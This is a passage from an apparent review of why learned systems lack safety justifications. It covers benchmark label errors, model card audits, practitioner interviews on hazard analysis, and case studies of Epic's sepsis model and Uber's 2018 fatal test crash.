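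Correcting errors did change the ranking in the database benchmarks. Jin and Zhu corrected 100 randomly chosen questions from BIRD's development set and reran 16 agents. Some agents moved by as many as nine places. CHESS's score rose from 62% to 81%, and it moved from seventh place to first. The ranking on the uncorrected sample correlated strongly with the ranking on the full uncorrected set (0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement), but only weakly with the ranking on the corrected sample (0.32).

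A hundred questions is a small sample for separating 16 agents, so some of the movement may be noise. The direction still makes sense. Differences between models mostly remain when a few percent of the labels are wrong, but when half are wrong, an agent can score much higher by making the same mistakes as the people who wrote the answers.

Cleaning has helped only somewhat. *SALUS* (2026), which describes an automated auditing tool, estimates that about 37% of the examples in BIRD's November 2025 update still have errors, as do 27% of those in Spider, a related benchmark. It calculates that two systems cannot be ranked if their BIRD scores are within about five points of each other. The tool costs about three cents per question, or roughly $51 for the 1,534 questions in BIRD's development set, so expense is no longer a good reason to skip the check.

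Flaws in a dataset are harder to repair than to detect. In *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026), language models rewrote flawed questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. The share of questions with at least two flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the rewritten questions had new flaws.

### Missing pedestrians

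For a pedestrian detector, the most worrying label error is leaving a person unlabelled, because this can hide a missed detection or make a correct one count as a false alarm.

*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) found that missing labels are the most common kind of error in KITTI. The training images lack labels for 17,371 objects, while 5,533 objects have a misplaced outline and 829 have the wrong category. Most of the errors involve small objects, which on a road are often just distant ones.

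How much missing labels matter depends on the safety requirement. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) describes a recheck of pedestrian labels and estimates that the original labellers missed between 42 and 683 pedestrians. The range is wide because it depends on how small a figure counts and how certain the checkers must be that it is a person. An auditor without a safety requirement has no basis for choosing a number in that range, but a safety engineer could set the minimum size from the braking distance. If the car needs to detect people within 80 metres, a missing label at 40 metres may conceal a hazard, while one at 150 metres does little harm.

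### What datasheets and model cards record

Researchers have proposed several standard documents to accompany datasets and models. A datasheet for a dataset, named after the specification sheets that come with electronic components, records why and how the data were collected, what they contain and what they are for. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) calls for similar information in a "data card".

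Model cards date from 2019. Under the same framework, they should cover intended uses, test results, risks and mitigations. UCSB Research Data Services' *The Value of Model Cards in Machine Learning Research* (2026) adds how the developers built the model and how people should not use it. A third format, FactSheets, comes closer to safety engineering. *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021) explains that FactSheets cover whole AI services and are based on a supplier's declaration of conformity, a safety document from industries such as telecommunications and transport.

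Model cards became the widely used format, largely through Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, analysed all 32,111 model cards on the site in October 2022. Fewer than half of the models had a card, but those that did accounted for 90% of downloads. The table shows how many cards had each section filled in.

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
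|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly describe how they made the model, but a safety engineer most needs the sections on how well it works and where it fails. Even when those sections are filled in, they may contain little useful information. Liang and colleagues used software to sort the sentences by topic, and it found actual results in only 27% of the evaluation sections, which would be about 4% of all model cards, though it may have missed some. The results were typically averages over a whole test set. Among the most popular models, 89% of the limitations sections contained disclaimers, such as a warning that the model is not for production use.

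### When a template fills the gap

Hugging Face now offers developers a model card template with headings for risks and limits. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) found 4,546 cards with a section on risks among those up to 2022, and 8% of these sections lacked any real information about risks. Among cards up to 2024, it found 64,116 with such a section, and 85% lacked this information, nearly always because the developer had left the template's placeholder text in place.

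The number of cards with the heading rose fourteenfold, but the number with something written under it only roughly doubled, from 4,179 to 9,668. Many of those were copies, and removing duplicates left 2,672 cards with distinct content. In some of these, developers had written only that the model "makes mistakes", which is true of every model and doesn't help anyone find hazards.

The gaps persist in more recent counts. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face Models*, ran an automated tool on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. On average, the tool could fill in 19.5% of the fields it associates with a model card. It found a declared dataset for 39% of the models and a licence for 73%.

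The tool probably understates what developers have written, because it looks for machine-readable information and may overlook ordinary prose. The results also depend on which cards are sampled. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 cards and found that over 90% included evaluation metrics, a far higher share than in Liang and colleagues' census. It also found that developers often mentioned safety evaluation, bias and limitations but rarely described them in depth. All of these audits found this weakness, though they differ on how many cards have it.

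Gaps in model documentation may be due to difficulty as well as negligence. According to Liang and colleagues, Hugging Face users told the company that limitations and intended uses were the hardest sections to write. A developer can copy training settings from a file but has to do new work to find out where a model fails.

### Transparency scores for large developers

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of general-purpose models on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their data, computing, models and users. The average score was 41. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

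The index's average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, but most of that progress appeared to be lost in 2025. Some of the fall is due to changes in the index, which introduced new indicators in 2025 and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. But some companies also became less open. AI21 Labs, though one of the top scorers, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

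Companies reported many test results, but often without enough detail for outsiders to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers cannot rule out that the models had seen the answers during training.

Wan and colleagues measure openness, so a company could get a high score by disclosing everything on their list even if its model is dangerous. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a format for reporting tests of language models, warns of "safetywashing", in which developers present a high completeness score as evidence that their evaluation was good.

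### From a card to an argument

Suppose a developer fills in every section of the pedestrian detector's model card honestly. The intended use is finding pedestrians in pictures from a car's camera. The training data are street photographs from three cities. The detector got 95% of 10,000 held-out pictures right, and accuracy may be lower at night.

A car maker who reads this card still can't decide whether to install the detector. The developer hasn't claimed that the detector is good enough for any use, so the car maker has no claim to accept or reject. The developer also gives no threshold for the 95% and no reason to think that 10,000 pictures from three cities are enough. "May be lower at night" could mean a miss rate of 6% or 40%.

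In *Ethical Assurance*, Burr and Leslie (2021) call datasheets, model cards and similar tools useful but "nowhere near enough" to turn principles into practice. One of their objections is that such tools come too late, after developers have made the decisions that matter. They recommend that developers build an assurance case during the project.

In *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the arguments from a finished document, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5. They had already analysed documents for GPT-OSS, Claude 3 and Gemma 3N. Two of the researchers picked out every claim about what the model could do or which threats OpenAI had dealt with, and a third helped settle disagreements. They found 74 claims and inferred from them 22 requirements that OpenAI seemed to be trying to meet.

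One of the requirements was that GPT-5 shall be fair. Khuu and colleagues redrew the relevant entry as a diagram with three parts:

- Conclusion: GPT-5 is fair.
- Strategy: benchmark the model's biases.
- Evidence: the model's result on BBQ, a test of social bias.

The argument is easy to criticise in this form, whereas in the card the same benchmark result looks like a solid fact. OpenAI did not define fairness or name the groups it applies to, and the whole argument relies on one benchmark. Khuu and colleagues note that other researchers had to add questions to BBQ to capture biases specific to Korea, so a good result on the original is weak evidence of fairness there. The diagram also has no passing score.

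Redrawing an entry as a diagram helps because someone has to write down the missing parts, which the redrawing does not itself supply. In this case, the researchers reconstructed the requirements, and OpenAI might dispute their reconstruction. The conclusion and the strategy are also so brief that a developer could draw many such diagrams without thinking hard about any of them.

The table does this for the detector's entry, "95% on 10,000 held-out pictures". The limit of 7% missed pedestrians within 50 metres comes from SMIRK, but the test results are invented.

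| Part | What the developer or car maker would write | In the card? |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | On unlit roads at night, the detector misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres | No |
| Context | A car whose hazard analysis produced the 7% limit | Only the general use |
| Acceptance criterion | The miss rate is below 7% with 95% confidence | No |
| Evidence | The test pictures include 300 such pedestrians, and the detector missed 12 | Only as part of the 95% |
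| Argument | The 300 are a random sample from the intended roads, none is in the training data, and the labels are correct, so the miss rate is below about 6.5% | No |

The claim passes narrowly, and a reviewer could challenge any row. Suppose the reviewer doubts the labels and has a second team check them. The team finds five more pedestrians in dark coats whom both the first labellers and the detector missed. Now the detector has missed 17 of 305, the upper bound rises to about 8%, and the claim fails. The score in the model card would fall only from 95% to 94.95%, because there would be just five more errors in 10,000 pictures.

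*Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool for writing such arguments in Jupyter notebooks, which combine text with runnable code. Data scientists already use these notebooks every day, so they do not need specialist software. In the paper's example, developers claim to have dealt with wrong labels in a test set of traffic sign pictures. Their evidence is a record of running the error-finding method that Northcutt and colleagues used and correcting the errors it found. They must also explain why the method is suitable and note which version of the data and model the evidence applies to, so a reviewer can tell when it is out of date.

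The criterion is that developers reduce errors as far as reasonably practicable. This standard safety engineering principle sets no numerical limit, so somebody still has to judge whether the remaining errors are few enough to support the claim about missed pedestrians.

### What model cards are good for

Model cards were invented for a different purpose from safety cases, so it would be unfair to criticise them only for failing to be safety cases. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes them as a way for people to compare models and judge which is best for their purposes. Somebody choosing among thousands of sentiment classifiers needs a short summary of each in a standard format, not a hazard analysis.

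Model cards also take little time to write. Liang and colleagues had an employee of Hugging Face write detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card took 40 minutes on average, which is too short for a credible hazard analysis. Weekly downloads of these models then rose moderately compared with similar models, so developers have a selfish reason to write cards in addition to the public benefit.

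On this view, the model card provides information for the safety argument, which the company that builds the car should write. This division of labour is sensible, and much of a good card would be useful to that company. The intended use helps to define the operational domain, the known limits are candidates for the hazard list, and the description of the training data helps to show that the test was independent. But the sections on limits and evaluation are among those that developers most often leave empty.

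Model cards would be much more useful as evidence if developers replaced the single score with counts of pedestrians and misses at each distance and light level. A car maker could then calculate upper bounds on the miss rates and compare them with its own limits. The developer would not need to know those limits, and could take the counts from existing test results if whoever labelled the pictures had recorded the distance and light level.

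## What practitioners and expert panels report

Audits show which parts of the documentation developers leave empty, but not why. Several teams have interviewed or surveyed the people who build and review learned systems about problems such as setting requirements, choosing data and looking for hazards. None of the teams asked developers directly why they don't write assurance cases, so readers have to infer the reasons from answers about these related problems.

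Practitioners give five reasons why tested and documented systems still lack a safety justification: development moves too fast, nobody is responsible for the whole system, safety methods don't fit learned components, employers reward things other than safety, and few developers have the skills to analyse hazards. Each calls for a different remedy. Training would help a company whose engineers lack those skills, but it would do little where managers judge engineers by how quickly they launch products.

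### Requirements that fall behind the system

The most recent evidence comes from the car industry. Saeeda and Abraham interviewed 13 practitioners and 3 researchers between March and June 2025 for *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (2026). All of them worked on perception, the sensors and software a car uses to detect its surroundings. New models, sensors and regulations keep changing the requirements, while documents, tests and safety analyses lag behind. Saeeda and Abraham call this backlog "requirements debt" and the safety part of it "assurance lag".

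Suppose a team extends the pedestrian detector so that it also predicts where each person will be in two seconds. If the braking software starts using these predictions before anyone has written down how accurate they must be, testers have no limit to check them against. The hazard analysis also still describes the car without this feature.

The interviews support part of this account. Participants described postponed validation and gaps in documentation, and one engineer said that risk analyses give different scores as the tools and methods change. But many of the published quotations show only that the technology is changing quickly, and Saeeda and Abraham inferred the consequences. They didn't measure how out of date the documents were at any company. Their account also explains why a safety case would go out of date better than it explains why a company would never write one.

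### Test data that nobody fully checks

Every claim in an assurance case needs somebody who can vouch for it, including the claim that the test data are independent of the training data. In *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026) asked ten people at one carmaker how that independence can fail.

All six practitioners who prepared data or built models had encountered data leakage, either at work or in academic projects. One had pooled images from several vehicles and randomly assigned 70% to training and 30% to validation. Cars film continuously, so a random split puts nearly identical frames in both sets. The two system designers and two verification engineers had never encountered leakage. They thought about data mainly in terms of coverage, and one designer never considered leakage because it arises later, during implementation.

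A verification engineer could therefore confirm that the test set has enough night scenes without asking whether the same streets are in the training set. The machine learning engineers knew to check for this. They compared images, grouped them by GPS location and distrusted results that looked too good, but they relied more on experience than on written policy. Those who had encountered leakage at work said they caught it in feasibility studies or pilots, though they couldn't have reported leaks they didn't notice.

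Two verification engineers can't represent a profession, but the interviews are better evidence than an opinion about causes because they showed directly who knew what. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026) cites a similar result from ten dataset practitioners in a single organisation, who considered quality a priority but had no shared definition of it and often judged it by ad hoc inspection. The paper, also drawing on interviews, proposes that teams should produce evidence that their data are fit for each specific claim the data support, which is much the same as what a safety engineer would ask for.

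### Standards written for other software

Some engineers try to write safety requirements for learned components, and complain that their standards lack guidance on how to do so. For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), Heyn, Knauss and colleagues interviewed ten people, mostly from car and telecommunications companies, and identified 17 challenges.

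Six of the ten said they had no requirements for the variety of the data or no criteria for when a dataset was complete. "How much in rainy conditions, and how much should be in snowy situations?" one asked. Others were unsure which conditions the system was meant for. In some cases the available data determined the operational domain, whereas a safety engineer would define the domain first and use it to decide what data was needed.

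Five interviewees said that the safety standards their companies used gave no suitable guidance. One pointed to ISO 26262, the main automotive standard for the safety of electronics and software. It sets acceptable fault rates for hardware, but for software it prescribes a development process instead of failure rates, much as aviation standards do. Neither approach quite fits a learned detector, because it is software that is expected to be wrong some of the time.

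Anyone can check this complaint against the standard, so it doesn't rest on testimony alone. It is partly out of date, because ISO/PAS 8800 now links safety requirements to datasets. But Babu and colleagues still describe the guidance in ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as limited. The National Academies committee concluded in 2025 that safety-critical uses need new standards and testing methods.

Interviewees had similar trouble specifying monitors. Engineers need to know how a model fails before they can decide what a monitor should detect. A confidence score is little help until somebody has measured how often the model is wrong at each confidence level. Cars also have limited computing power for running monitors, and a monitor that rejects doubtful detections will reject some correct ones.

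One engineer objected that companies had moved the responsibility for safety from the model to the monitor, and thought it should rest on both. Heyn and colleagues agree, partly because monitors could then be lighter and faster. Bloomfield and Rushby, who want safety to depend as little as possible on the learned component, would presumably reply that this makes safety depend again on the part nobody understands. Who is right probably depends on how much risk is tolerable, since a model can be relied on for only as much of a safety requirement as testers can confirm it meets.

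Some of the difficulty is commercial. An engineer said that one model was a black box because the supplier would not disclose the details. A car maker in that position has to argue that a component is safe without being allowed to examine it.

These numbers are too small to show how common each problem is. Contacts at the companies suggested whom to interview, so the ten interviewees were not a random sample. Even if they had been, five out of ten would be compatible with anything from 19% to 81% of such practitioners. All three car-industry teams include researchers from the same two universities in Gothenburg, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among unrelated teams would be.

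### Two ways of looking for hazards

A safety case depends on a list of hazards, which engineers can produce with established methods. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), used on the space shuttle and American nuclear plants, starts from the parts of a system. Engineers list what each part should do and how it could fail. They score each failure from 1 to 10 on its severity, how often its cause occurs, and how likely it is to escape detection. Multiplying the scores gives a risk priority number. In an invented example, a pedestrian detector might score 10 × 4 × 6 = 240 for missing a pedestrian on a wet night and 8 × 5 × 3 = 120 for reporting a pedestrian who isn't there, so the team would work on the misses first.

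System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the losses that people want to avoid, and looks at how the parts control one another:

1. Engineers name the losses, such as a pedestrian's death, and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each part and what feedback comes back. The braking software controls the brakes and receives detections, and the driver can override it.
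3. For each control action, they ask when it would be unsafe. The car might not brake when it should, brake when it shouldn't, brake at the wrong moment or release the brakes too soon.
4. They work out how each of these could happen.

The answers in the last step may not involve a broken part. For example, a driver who has watched the car brake by itself a hundred times may stop watching the road. An engineer who checks the parts one at a time could easily overlook this. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that without a systematic method, nobody can be highly confident that a safety case covers every significant risk.

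In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) asked 30 machine learning practitioners at six companies what they thought of these methods. The interviewers introduced each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre and a surgical technique as examples, and then discussed it with the practitioners for ten minutes.

In their jobs, the participants assessed social and ethical risks mostly by brainstorming, reading and designing new tests for each project. They strongly agreed that either method would give this work more structure. One research scientist called explicit failure modes "a really useful framework for machine learning systems". Several liked that STPA starts from the people who could be harmed.

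Participants also had doubts about FMEA and STPA. A neural network doesn't have separate parts with separate functions that an analyst could list. Participants often couldn't tell whether a social harm was 10% or 90% likely, so FMEA scores would be guesses. One scientist found it very difficult to get machine learning teams to write down a model of their entire system, which the second step of STPA requires. Participants also wondered how either method would work for a language model or image generator with no defined application.

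This is weak evidence about whether the methods work, because it consists of first impressions, only two participants were engineers, and nobody carried out an analysis. Rismani and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Martelaro and colleagues, who interviewed eight people and concluded that existing hazard analysis tools can't readily support machine learning. The two studies differ in emphasis. To settle which is right, researchers would have to go beyond interviews and give the same system to several teams, have some of them use FMEA or STPA, and count the hazards each team found.

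### What employers reward

All participants had been in their jobs for at least a year, so they could speak with more authority about their own organisations. They said that research teams get credit for papers and product teams for launches, and risk assessment can delay both. According to one ethics analyst, it is hard to get product teams to fix problems "because they just want to launch the product". When several products used the same dataset, it was unclear whether the researchers or the product managers should check it. The people who assessed a component sometimes had no power to change it.

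A product manager described FMEA and STPA as "so far from where our engineering culture is at". The manager thought that for engineers to do such analysis themselves, companies would have to change the incentives dramatically and perhaps hire an entirely new type of person. On this view, skills are scarce partly because people don't learn methods that their employers don't reward.

Most of this testimony comes from one side. Rismani and colleagues started with their own contacts and recruited people who assess or research risks, not the product teams those people complained about. The product teams might answer that the reviewers can't agree on what a risk is, and the participants did use several definitions.

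People who work with data describe a similar problem. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 practitioners in India, the United States and East and West Africa who worked on applications such as cancer detection and loan decisions. The researchers call data the most "under-valued and de-glamorised" aspect of AI. When teams neglect it, early faults compound into what the researchers call data cascades, which are hard to see, appear late and are often avoidable. They report that 92% of the practitioners, about 49 people, had experienced at least one cascade. This is a share of practitioners, not projects, so someone who had a cascade in only one of ten projects is still counted.

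Neglecting a learned component's data means neglecting its specification. No single team controls the data work. Google Research's *Data Cascades in Machine Learning* notes that it can involve collectors, annotators and developers as well as database, legal and licensing teams. Someone who prevents a data cascade has no visible result to show, whereas a developer who improves the model can point to a higher score.

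In *Practices for Engineering Trustworthy Machine Learning Applications*, Serban, van der Blom and colleagues (2021) drew up 14 practices from the literature and asked teams how fully they had adopted each. Teams adopted security assurance least, and risk assessments and outside audits were also rare. Teams more often had a set of responsible AI values or a process for deciding trade-offs. Adopting values costs little and doesn't delay a product, so incentives could explain this pattern, but so could a shortage of skills.

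Of the survey's 103 responses, 42 were usable. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of up to 15 percentage points, and these respondents chose to take part and graded themselves. People who volunteer for a survey on trustworthy engineering probably care about it more than most, so actual adoption in 2021 may have been even lower than reported. Assurance cases were not among the 14 practices, which suggests that they were not prominent in the literature Serban and colleagues searched.

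### The National Academies' account of the divide

The National Academies committee describes the problem as a divide between machine learning researchers and the safety community, who must reconcile their different methods, standards and cultures before machine learning can reach its potential in safety-critical systems. The committee criticises the researchers for seeming ready to enter such fields "without carefully examining all the risks", and describes the safety community as sceptical of AI models. Some safety standards forbid certain uses of machine learning, and most of the safety community's many techniques for checking software require a specification, which learned components don't have.

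According to the committee, machine learning researchers tend to look for general-purpose solutions that work in many environments, which they seldom define except implicitly through the training or test data. Safety engineers instead narrow the operational domain until the evidence covers it. A detector that works only on country roads in daylight would disappoint a researcher who wants one that works everywhere, but the claim that it works there can be defended. Large language models are the extreme case, because their usefulness comes from having no fixed domain. This is why Rismani and colleagues' participants didn't know where to start with them.

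If this is right, better incentives and more training would not be enough. A developer with plenty of time and a good knowledge of STPA still can't analyse the hazards of a model whose use nobody has specified. Either the developer has to restrict the use, or the companies that build products on the model have to analyse the hazards of each product.

The committee wants manufacturers to demonstrate that a safety-critical system is sufficiently safe before broad use, whereas people may presume that an innovative machine learning product works until it fails. It suggests advance review like that of the ethics boards that oversee research on human subjects. To bring the professions together, it recommends joint conferences, graduate courses that combine machine learning with systems safety, and better technical education for regulators. It cites as a precedent a US research programme from the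 start of the century that combined computing with the engineering of physical systems.

The committee's statement that the communities interact minimally is the judgment of a well-informed panel. The committee doesn't count joint projects or shared authors to support it, and it names several conferences where the communities can already meet. In Askarpour and colleagues' count, machine learning venues published slightly more papers on the safety of learned systems than safety venues did. But two groups can write about the same subject without reading each other's work. At the carmaker Babu and colleagues studied, engineers developing the same products differed in their knowledge of data leakage.

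### Complaints about assurance

Machine learning practitioners complain mainly that safety engineering is slow, produces too much paperwork, and assumes a fixed specification. Assurance engineers share some of these complaints. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases and had an average of 16 years' experience. When asked what prevents people from checking whether a case deserves confidence, 13 mentioned the extra work, 12 the lack of usable guidance, and 7 problems with safety culture.

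The complaint about paperwork is fair, at least for some methods. An industrial case can have around 500 claims and other elements, and one published technique for calculating confidence in the top claim needs at least three numbers for each, or 1,500 judgments in all. Thirteen of the 19 had a negative opinion of such calculations, and only two had used one on a real system. Their distrust has some experimental support. Two other researchers, Graydon and Holloway, tried to reproduce the worked examples for several of these techniques and mostly failed or got implausible results.

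The complaint about fixed specifications is weaker, because it applies to only one way of writing assurance cases. Six of the 19 wanted an assurance case to be a live model that engineers update along with the system. That would suit a team that retrains often, but a team that can't keep its requirements current will struggle to keep the case current too.

Safety cases can also be worth the effort. One participant's company had written them for every release. When its engineers began deliberately looking for reasons to doubt the arguments, they found about 25 problems they had missed, about 12 of them hard to fix. This is a single anecdote, but it describes problems found, not just a feeling that the work was useful. It also suggests that the earlier cases, written without that scrutiny, had given too much reassurance.

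The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes the adoption of safety cases as limited and inconsistent, and their suitability for general-purpose models as contested, though several leading developers now refer to them in their risk frameworks.

### Which explanations anyone has tested

| Explanation | Who reports it | What evidence there is beyond testimony |
|---|---|---|
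| Employers reward other things | Rismani and colleagues; Sambasivan and colleagues | Indirect: when NeurIPS required impact statements, only 10% of authors opted out |
| Development moves too fast | Saeeda and Abraham; Rismani and colleagues | None: nobody compared teams with fast and slow release schedules |
| Developers lack the skills | Rismani and colleagues; National Academies | None: nobody trained some teams and compared them with others |
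| Nobody is responsible for the whole system | Babu and colleagues; Rismani and colleagues | Partial: interviews at one carmaker show divided knowledge, but not its effect on safety |
| The methods don't fit learned components | Heyn and colleagues; National Academies | The most: the text of the standards, and technical results such as the weakness of code coverage as a test of neural networks |

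The problem in the last explanation has the strongest evidence, but it isn't necessarily the main reason developers write no assurance cases. Developers who have never attempted one can't have given up because the method didn't fit, so incentives are a more likely reason for them.

Diemert and colleagues describe a 2008 study in which ten engineers from three Swedish car companies expected safety cases to add to their workload and worried that suppliers would withhold information. From 2011, ISO 26262 required safety cases for car electronics and software, and car makers began to write them despite these objections, so the extra work was evidently manageable once it was mandatory. But those cases were for conventional software. A requirement can also lead people to write a safety case without looking hard for its faults, and 12 of the 19 practitioners interviewed in 2024 gave compliance as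 a reason for writing theirs.

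## The record of deployed systems and the effect of regulation

Car makers wrote safety cases once a standard required them, but that doesn't show that their cars became safer. Nobody has required a justification for some systems, exempted similar ones and compared the results, so the available evidence is the history of particular systems. Three of them are unusually well documented: a hospital model that no regulator reviewed, a test car that killed a pedestrian, and a fleet of driverless taxis whose operator chose to build a safety case.

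### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and about one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, so a program that spotted sepsis before doctors did would be very valuable. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model for this purpose in 2018 without review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

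The model reads a patient's record every 15 or 20 minutes and gives a risk score from 0 to 100. Researchers usually judge such scores by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that researchers tested the model on nearly 40,000 stays at the university's own hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised an alert for almost one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis, so staff would have to examine eight people to find one case. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies with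 a total of 922,754 cases and found a similar AUC of 0.65, with very large differences between hospitals.

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. Epic had defined sepsis differently, identifying it from billing codes and dating its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Its figure therefore measured how well the model predicted sepsis that clinicians had recognised, with onset counted from when they recognised it.

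In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) showed how much the timing matters. They scored the same model three times on 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital, counting fewer predictions each time. Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of the stays.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis patients flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
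| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before clinicians ordered any relevant test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, about 5% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis, roughly the same share as would be found by choosing patients at random. The model's inputs included antibiotic orders, so some of its apparent ability to predict sepsis came from doctors having already begun treatment.

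The last row may slightly understate the model's performance, because the first sign of suspicion was often a lactate test, and a doctor who orders one may still be unsure and could benefit from a warning. When Kamran and colleagues counted every prediction up to the first order for antibiotics or fluids, the AUROC was 0.55, which is still poor.

In assurance-case terms, Epic attached its evidence to the wrong claim. Hospitals needed to know that the model would warn staff about sepsis they had not yet noticed, in time to treat it. Epic's figure supported the weaker claim that patients whom clinicians treat for sepsis tend to have higher scores. An argument connecting the two would have had to state that the predictions came before the treatment, which a reviewer could have checked with records that hospitals already held. These studies show that hospitals relied on a benefit nobody had demonstrated,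 though none shows that the model harmed anyone.

### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022 that addresses several of the criticisms and lets each hospital tune the model to its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, which is consistent with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. It was still 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only predictions made before clinicians suspected sepsis, so the claim of early warning now has direct support. The original version scored 0.65 to 0.84 at the same hospitals.

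The evidence for how the sepsis model performs on a ward is weaker. If a hospital sets the alert level to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 74% and 87% of the patients it flags will not have sepsis. The alert level needed to do this was a score of 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's setting could get very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports 0.86 for the new version when each patient counts once, but 0.62 when each prediction counts separately, which is how staff receive them.

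The 60% detection rate also excludes some sepsis cases. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded anyone who developed sepsis in that period. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as misses, the model catches 60% of the remaining 70%, or about 42% of all cases.

Wong and colleagues wanted to run both versions silently and compare them, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. Alerts can also change which patients get tests and antibiotics, and the study used those orders to decide who had sepsis. These problems made it hard to collect evidence that would have been easy to collect before release. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan result, 95 organisations were using the new version and more than 100 were still using the old one.

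### The Uber test car

In March 2018, an Uber car running automated driving software killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, paid at least as much attention to how Uber managed risk as to the perception failure usually emphasized, in which the software kept changing its classification of the woman. The probable cause in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is that the operator behind the wheel was looking at her phone. The contributing causes include Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators, which investigators attributed to an inadequate safety culture, as well as the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and weak oversight by the state of Arizona.

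Uber knew that its experimental software would make mistakes, so the safety of the tests depended on other layers of protection to catch them. The table lists each layer and what investigators found about it.

| Protection | What investigators found |
|---|---|
| The software predicts where pedestrians will go | It didn't expect people to cross away from a crosswalk, and it discarded the woman's earlier positions each time it reclassified her |
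| The car brakes in an emergency | It waited one second in case of a false alarm, and it was not programmed to brake hard if that would only soften the impact |
| The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency brake acts as a backup | Uber had switched it off to avoid possible radar interference |
| The operator watches the road and takes over | She was streaming a television show, and Uber rarely checked the videos of its operators |
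| A second operator notices what the first one misses | Uber had cut its crews from two people to one in autumn 2017, which let it run more cars |

Each of these decisions had a reason. For example, the one-second delay guarded against ghost braking. But the delay made sense only if the operator was paying attention, and Uber had evidence that this assumption was weak. It had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. An engineer required to state "the operator will take over within a second" as a written claim would have had to account for those 18 cases.

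Uber also knew that jaywalkers were a hazard. Its operators met them on their routes and trained on a closed course with motorised dummies that stepped into the road. The people who designed the training planned for jaywalking, but the software was not built to anticipate it. Babu and colleagues found the same division of knowledge at a carmaker.

Testing didn't reveal the problem, although Uber's cars had driven the 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times. That is at most 560,000 miles, or about 0.6% of the distance that American traffic covers for each traffic death.

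After the crash, Uber re-enabled the Volvo's automatic emergency braking, changed its software to keep the tracking history of reclassified objects, removed the one-second delay before braking and put a second person back in the car. It resumed testing after nine months. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision. Uber ran the simulation itself, knowing what had gone wrong, so it isn't an independent test. But most of the changes were ordinary engineering, and a hazard analysis could plausibly have prompted them before the crash.

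Nobody had required Uber to justify that its self-driving tests were safe. Fortune (2019) reported that the company's self-driving unit had no standalone safety division and no formal safety plan. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, invited developers to submit a safety self-assessment but did not require it. Uber submitted its report nearly eight months after the crash. Arizona had no process for approving tests on the basis of safety.

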